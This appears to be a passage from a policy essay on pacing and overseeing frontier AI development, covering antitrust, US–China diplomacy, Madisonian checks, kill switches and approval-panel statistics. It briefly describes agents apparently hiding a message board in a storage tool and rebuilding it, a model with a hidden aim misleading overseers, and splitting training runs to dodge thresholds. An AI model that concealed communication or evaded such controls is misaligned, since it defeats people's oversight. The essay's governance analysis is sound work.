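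After embedded evaluators, Amodei's next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They might limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Limiting the use of AI to improve AI would address Amodei's worry more directly, but an inspector would have to decide how much of a new idea came from a person. In a second essay on 30 November, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes, he asked for legislation that includes "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement".

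Some researchers inside the companies have been blunter. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the September essay, saying the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk replied to Amodei within hours, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Agreeing that everyone should slow down doesn't commit a company to anything until someone proposes a number.

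Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A common speed limit would tend to keep companies in their current positions, which benefits whoever is ahead. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel because large companies could afford to comply and new ones could not. These objections are good reasons for someone else to set the limit, but they do not show that a limit is unnecessary, since a leading company can be self-interested and still be right about the danger.

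If the chief executives of four companies agreed on how fast AI should advance, they would form a council as small as any they run. They would decide how soon patients get new medicines and how much danger everyone else faces, and nobody outside the companies could overrule them. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. They point out that society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Chief executives who meet to slow training could also start discussing prices or which customers should get the best models.

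### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow development risk breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn the most obvious agreements of this kind without considering their benefits. If the restriction is part of a wider legitimate collaboration, judges instead weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

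Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society told the US Supreme Court that its rule against engineers bidding against one another on price was needed because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers had no authority to decide otherwise.

The companies can still do a lot without breaking the law. Holland & Knight distinguishes joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, from a collective promise to slow down. A federal law partly protects such joint research. Each company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, but with no assurance that others will follow.

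Amodei wants more than this. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that he asked for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A waiver would remove one of the few outside checks on the companies just as they began to act together. If Congress granted one, it could limit the waiver to a year, publish the agreement and require an official to attend the meetings.

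A law that set the same limit for every company would not need a waiver, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing.

### The United States and China

A limit that applies only to American companies may not last long. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but by his own account American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, a six-week delay would shorten the American lead slightly, while a year's delay could eliminate it. The United States might lose less of its lead than this suggests, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and would lose some of that help. Better protection against theft would extend the lead further.

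Neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the idea a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. China's suspicion is understandable, since an agreement among democracies to pace themselves while staying ahead would leave China permanently behind.

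After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement included no limit on training, but a channel could still stop each side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

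An agreement on limits would need inspections. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Inspectors could count AI chips in a large data centre, as they could missiles, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. Neither government would want foreign inspectors to read its companies' code.

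### When each arrangement would be safest

The five arrangements carry different dangers:

| Arrangement | Abuse of power | Error | Speed | Theft | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single national project | Company and state combine | Nobody can rush ahead of it, but few outsiders can catch its mistakes | Can pause, unless its purpose is to beat a rival | Fewer sites, but a bigger target | Voters in one country |
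| Several companies | Rivals can resist and expose it | The least careful may act first | A race, unless a law slows everyone | More sites to protect | Weak without laws |
| International project | No one country commands it, but nobody outside can resist it | Experts from many countries can check | Slow to set up | Many governments hold secrets | Broad, if rivals join |
| Open Global Investment | Depends on who holds the votes | Much as for the companies | Quick to start, but investors want growth | Much as for the companies | Wide ownership, weighted by wealth |
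| Open weights | Nobody has exclusive access to that model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Spreads abilities quickly | Nothing left to steal | Open to all, including those who never agreed to the risk |

A single national project would be safest if misaligned AI were much more dangerous than ambitious people, if regulation could not slow private companies, and if the project had a long enough lead to proceed carefully. It would also need leaders who could still be removed after their AI became powerful. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to guarantee this.

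An international project would be safer than the alternatives only if the United States and China both joined, or if its members had a lead that outsiders could not close. The members would also need to be able to detect secret projects elsewhere. The voting rules would have to prevent any one country from controlling the project or bringing it to a halt.

Open Global Investment needs outside shareholders with enough votes to change a decision, and a home government that respects their rights even when officials are frightened. It also needs shareholders who accept lower profits for safety, or a law that requires them to. Publishing the weights of the most capable models would be safest only if defence became easier than attack, so that a thousand careful users could protect everyone from one malicious user.

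Having several companies develop frontier AI is safest if none gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest and a common rule binds even the least careful. At the end of 2026 the leading companies are within a few months of one another, so they meet the first condition for now. The second is not met in the United States, which has no general federal law binding them all. Passing one would be easier than merging the companies or persuading rival powers to build AI together, and Congress could repeal it if it proved to be a mistake.

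## Dividing the power to start, check and stop

Even a good common rule needs people to apply it, and whoever can stop any company's training run has considerable power over all the companies. The Americans who drafted the constitution of 1787 faced the same problem with government as a whole. James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 newspaper essay defending that constitution, argues that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also control itself.

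### Madison's argument

Madison did not expect officials to be good, so he wanted to divide power among several departments and give each "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as a veto. The motives come from tying officials' ambitions to their office, so they lose something when another department takes over their work. He thought the members of one department should have as little part as possible in choosing the members of another, and should not depend on another department for their pay. He made an exception for how judges are chosen, because they need special qualifications and their permanent posts soon make them independent of whoever chose them.

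Overseers of frontier AI tend to have either the power to stop a release or an incentive to use that power, but not both. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that would lose money. Outside evaluators have an incentive to find faults because doing so builds their reputations, but they cannot stop a release.

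Madison also doubted that an absolute veto would work. Its holder might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions, and it might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. A power to cancel a project worth billions of dollars has the same drawbacks. Few people would use it over one ambiguous test result, though they might well order a three-day stop.

### Seven functions

A decision about a frontier model involves at least seven functions, and some of them should not be in the same hands:

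| Function | A suitable holder | A combination that defeats the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose a step | The company | Proposing and verifying, because the company marks its own work |
| Verify the evidence | Outside evaluators with their own access | Verifying and approving, because evaluators who approved a model would be slow to report their own mistake |
| Approve the step | A panel with no stake in the company | Approving and proposing, which company boards do now |
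| Stop it | Several bodies, each able to act alone for a short time | Stopping and restarting, if only the company can do either |
| Restart it | The panel, on new evidence | Restarting and proposing, because the company can end any stop the next day |
| Appoint | Several public bodies, each filling some seats | Appointing both the evaluators and the panel |
| Change the rules | A legislature | Changing the rules and proposing, because the company can release itself from a promise |

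Letting a company verify its own proposals can be dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the American regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. A company that can rewrite its own promises may also drop them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Restarting gets less attention than stopping. If OpenAI's team had needed an outsider's approval to restart its tests in July 2026, the outsider might have asked why the agents had been using the storage tool so heavily, and so found the message board before the agents could rebuild it.

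A legislature can leave technical rules to others but should decide the most significant questions itself, including how much risk of catastrophe to accept. Caputo notes that American courts expect Congress to be extremely explicit when it lets an agency decide a matter of great significance.

Software can enforce some of these separations. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its stricter mode, nobody can approve a version they wrote, however senior they are. The check sits in the part of the system that changes a document's status, so tampering with the user interface does not bypass it. A company could apply the same rule to training runs.

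AI systems can undo the separation without anyone noticing. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as centres of power, alongside people, states and businesses. Whether or not that is the best description, a single model might write a company's code, monitor its agents and summarise the evidence for its overseers. Three separate bodies would then depend on that model, and an error or hidden aim in it could mislead them all.

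### How many bodies should have to agree

Suppose that five bodies judge a proposed step and that each, like the five developers in the earlier example, wrongly approves a dangerous step or refuses a safe one with probability 0.2. If they err independently, requiring all five to approve lets a dangerous step through only 0.03% of the time but blocks a safe one 67% of the time. Now suppose that half the time all five follow the same evidence, which is itself wrong with probability 0.2. The chance that a dangerous step goes ahead rises to

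0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.10.

The same method gives the results for the other rules:

| Approvals needed | Dangerous step goes ahead, if errors are independent | Safe step blocked, if errors are independent | Dangerous step goes ahead, if evidence is shared half the time | Safe step blocked, if evidence is shared half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% | 44% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% | 23% | 10% |
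| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 10% | 44% |

Each extra approval prevents many dangerous steps if the approvers make errors independently. But when they rely on the same evidence, going from three approvals to five lowers the share of dangerous steps approved only from 13% to 10%, and more than triples the share of safe steps blocked.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how many approvals a committee should require. The answer depends on how many of the proposals are good, how much a good one gains and how much a bad one loses. Suppose that one in five proposed steps is dangerous, so that before anyone votes the odds that a step is safe are 4 to 1. Each body is four times as likely to approve a safe step as a dangerous one. An approval therefore multiplies the odds by four, and a refusal divides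 them by four. If the errors are independent, the odds become

- 16 to 1 after three approvals and two refusals;
- 256 to 1 after four approvals and one refusal;
- 4,096 to 1 after five approvals.

A step is worth taking on average when the odds that it is safe are greater than the loss from a dangerous step divided by the gain from a safe one. A majority vote is therefore enough if the loss is up to 16 times the gain, but all five bodies should have to agree if it is 1,000 times the gain. If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, even a unanimous vote does not justify going ahead.

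### Why new evidence is worth more than another vote

Shared evidence weakens a unanimous vote much more than the table suggests. If the five bodies follow the same evidence half the time, five approvals raise the odds of safety to only about 23 to 1, compared with 4,096 to 1 when their errors are independent. A single body's approval gives 16 to 1, so the other four add very little.

Four approvals and one refusal would be better evidence here than five approvals. The refusal shows that the bodies were not all following the same evidence, and the odds return to 256 to 1. In practice, bodies nearly always share some evidence, so the difference would be smaller. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an old example of distrust of unanimity, a rule in the Babylonian Talmud under which an accused person went free if every judge voted to convict. A panel that wanted to look independent could stage an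 objection, so people should look at what a dissenter examined as well as how the dissenter voted.

Statisticians describe shared error by asking how many independent votes a group is really worth. For n members the usual formula is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. In the example φ is 0.5, so the five bodies are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of extra bodies could bring the total above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimates in general.

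The overseers of AI companies will probably use AI to read records, and AI systems share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The nine were worth about two independent votes. On one set of questions, the models were right 91% of the time when all nine agreed. Equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing models from different families did not eliminate the shared errors.

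*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on similar questions and again found the equivalent of only about two votes. The panel improved when the researchers replaced some of its most accurate members with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. None of these experiments used safety records, so the exact numbers may not apply to safety evaluations. But the results suggest choosing a second team of evaluators for its different methods, even if its reputation is slightly lower. Each team should have the raw records, design its own tests, and write down its view before reading anyone else's.

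### When stopping should be easier than starting

Since a stop is usually easier to reverse than a start, it makes sense to require four approvals for an irreversible step and let any one body order a stop. This is tolerable only if a single body's stop is short and a longer one needs more support, because when any body can stop a run, all five must allow it to continue. If their errors are independent, 67% of safe runs would be wrongly stopped by at least one of them.

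Stopping a model can also cause harm. A hospital may depend on a released model, and a security team may be using one to fight off an attack. Rules that make stopping easy suit training and internal use better than services that other people rely on.

Politicians have begun to propose emergency stops for AI, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger a "kill switch", what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies and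 that developers should have to show they can shut down their models. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

A state power of this kind would fit another of Madison's arguments, that dividing power between national and state governments provides a "double security" because each would watch the other. If a president pressured a federal panel to approve a favoured project, California could still stop a company there, unless Congress had overridden the state's laws.

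### The tests in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test of whether someone really holds one of these powers. They would ask each company who inside it can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never used or tested a stop can still pass by admitting it.

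OpenAI's Control Room is a useful case for these tests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that each research job must register and receive an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the computers running the model check that the identifier is still valid. If someone cancels the identifier, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds, although the rest of its software may keep running.

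Outsiders could check the 35-second figure if OpenAI let them, but CIOL reports that the company has disclosed no independent test results and has not said how often it has stopped a job or how many alerts were false. CIOL also does not name anyone who must give the order to stop. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives that order, so a faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

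A drill has the same weakness. It can show that the stopping mechanism works, but the people taking part know they are not giving up a lead over a competitor. Unannounced drills would be more realistic, and records of real stops would be better evidence still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI governance, likewise calls for records of actual intervention as well as legal powers.

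Companies could satisfy the other tests without changing much. They could name an executive who has no real choice, or set a date for a weak measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, but staff could inflate it by proposing plans with obvious faults and then correcting them. The researchers expect companies to game these numbers and want a supervisor to keep the raw records.

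The paper also asks each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and one outside team reviews them in turn, taking four months for each. The first review ends four months after its model was finished. The sixth ends nine months after its model was finished, and by then the company has finished three newer ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved questions that pass from one generation of models to the next "review debt".

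They concede that neither time measures safety, since a short review can be better than a long one. They therefore want each company to say in advance what a review must settle before the next step. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is simpler, but as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes it, the wait ends whether or not anyone has finished checking the model. Requiring the review to be finished first would avoid this, but it would also give the company a reason to ask for an easier review.

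The evidence for the whole approach is thin. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, and observes that almost all began as one simple rule. Its authors chose memorable examples, so the list cannot show how many simple rules failed. The paper describes the examples as illustrations and discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. It also proposes a body of five to seven people to judge companies' answers. Only its members could remove one another, and the plan does not name an outside body to appoint them. The body would only publish opinions, but if it later gained the power to stop companies, it would closely resemble guardianship.

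### Supporting parts and how they fail

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal over an unwelcome vote, but they do little good if one person appoints every member. If a panel has five members with staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, and a president who fills every vacancy will have chosen a majority by the third year and four of the five by the fourth. Giving each seat a different appointer prevents this. In the United States, such a panel might have to be a state body, because the president can now dismiss most federal officials who enforce the law.

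Emergency powers should expire, but governments often renew them out of habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. An emergency there ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and while the first extension needs only an ordinary majority, later ones need 60% of the members. With AI, the danger is that an order to stop a system could lapse while members were still arguing or because they had failed to turn up. The rules should cover what happens if too few people vote.

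Publication can be delayed until it is safe if the date is set in advance. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Similarly, a panel could announce a decision the day it is made and explain it 90 days later. Only another body, such as a court, should be able to grant more time. A panel that could extend its own deadline might do so to spare the company and its own members embarrassment, which would be an early sign of capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record a supervisor's decisions not to act, so that outsiders can notice a supervisor that never acts.

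Tamper-evident logs make it hard to change past entries without being detected. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The company could recompute every later fingerprint, but outsiders who held a copy of the latest one would notice. Such a log cannot show what nobody recorded, and it can grow too long for anyone to read. A panel can also be overloaded if it must approve too much. If each decision took half a day, a panel could handle about 500 in a working year. It should therefore concentrate on a few kinds of step, such as very large training runs and letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

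Cryptography can require several parties to approve a step. In a simple version for two people, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. One point does not reveal the key, because countless lines pass through it, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. Using a suitable curve instead of a line, the key can be shared among five people so that any four can recover it but three cannot. The key could unlock a model's saved weights, or create the permission that a system like Control Room checks. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that would go further by replacing new AI chips with ones that are impractical for training and could be set to run only approved models.

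A company might avoid these locks by relabelling one large training run as several small ones. If runs above 100 units of computing power need approval, the company could do four runs of 90 units, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and train a model with 360 units without any approval. The law should therefore count all the computing that went into a model's weights. The company might also train on undeclared computers, which only inspections or purchase records would reveal.

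### The five people again

The five people in the earlier example faced a worrying test result partway through a training run, with a rival three months behind and no duty to tell anyone. Suppose instead that the law gives their company outside evaluators and a panel of five members appointed by different parties. The directors can still stop the run, but they cannot overrule anyone else's decision to stop it.

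- Hour 0: The monitoring team records the result. The log sends a fingerprint to the outside evaluators, so nobody can quietly delete the entry.
- Hour 1: The head of the team orders a 72-hour stop under her own name. Engineers save a copy of the partly trained model and isolate it from other systems.
- Hour 3: The directors meet. They can put their objections on record, but the value of their shares no longer affects whether the run continues tonight.
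- Hour 6: Two outside teams begin work separately on the raw records. Before they run any tests, each writes down what would convince it that the original tests were faulty.
- Hour 24: The panel asks the rival's evaluators, in confidence, whether its model has behaved in the same way. The directors could not have asked this safely.
- Hour 72: If both teams have traced the result to a fault in the tests, training resumes. Otherwise three of the five panel members can extend the stop by up to 28 days. If too few members vote, it continues for one week and then lapses.
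- Day 31: The extended stop expires. Training may resume in isolation unless three members find the evidence strong enough to cancel the run, and the company can appeal to a court. Letting the finished model work on its successor needs four approvals.
- Day 90: The panel publishes who ordered the stop, how members voted and why, without the details that would help a thief.

If the model is deceptive, the outcome depends on the two outside teams. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly blaming the tests, both will do so 4% of the time, or 12% if they follow the same evidence half the time. Directors who all relied on one briefing with the same error rate would be wrong 20% of the time. This arrangement also lets more people learn the secret. At the 1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, the chance of a leak within a year rises from 5% with five people to 33% with forty.

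If the warning was false, the company loses between 3 and 31 days. Suppose that each team has an 80% chance of finding the fault in the first three days, which is generous because the monitoring team expected to need weeks. Both succeed 64% of the time, so if every other case takes the full 31 days, the average delay is

0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 13 days.

One false warning would use up at most about a third of the company's three-month lead, and seven average ones would use up all of it. If idle computers cost $5 million a day, the longest stop would cost $155 million. That stop would be worthwhile on average if it had more than a 15.5% chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, or more than about a 0.16% chance of preventing $100 billion.

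The company should not punish the head of the team for a false warning. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point to its rule against punishing workers for doing so. If the company disciplined her, the next person with an ambiguous result would probably wait for more evidence.

A delay hurts a company's competitive position mostly because its rival keeps working. If the same law applied to the rival, and both companies had false warnings about equally often, both would lose time but the gap between them would stay roughly the same on average. The law might not apply to a rival in another country, and the directors could then fairly argue that a month's delay had brought that rival a month closer.
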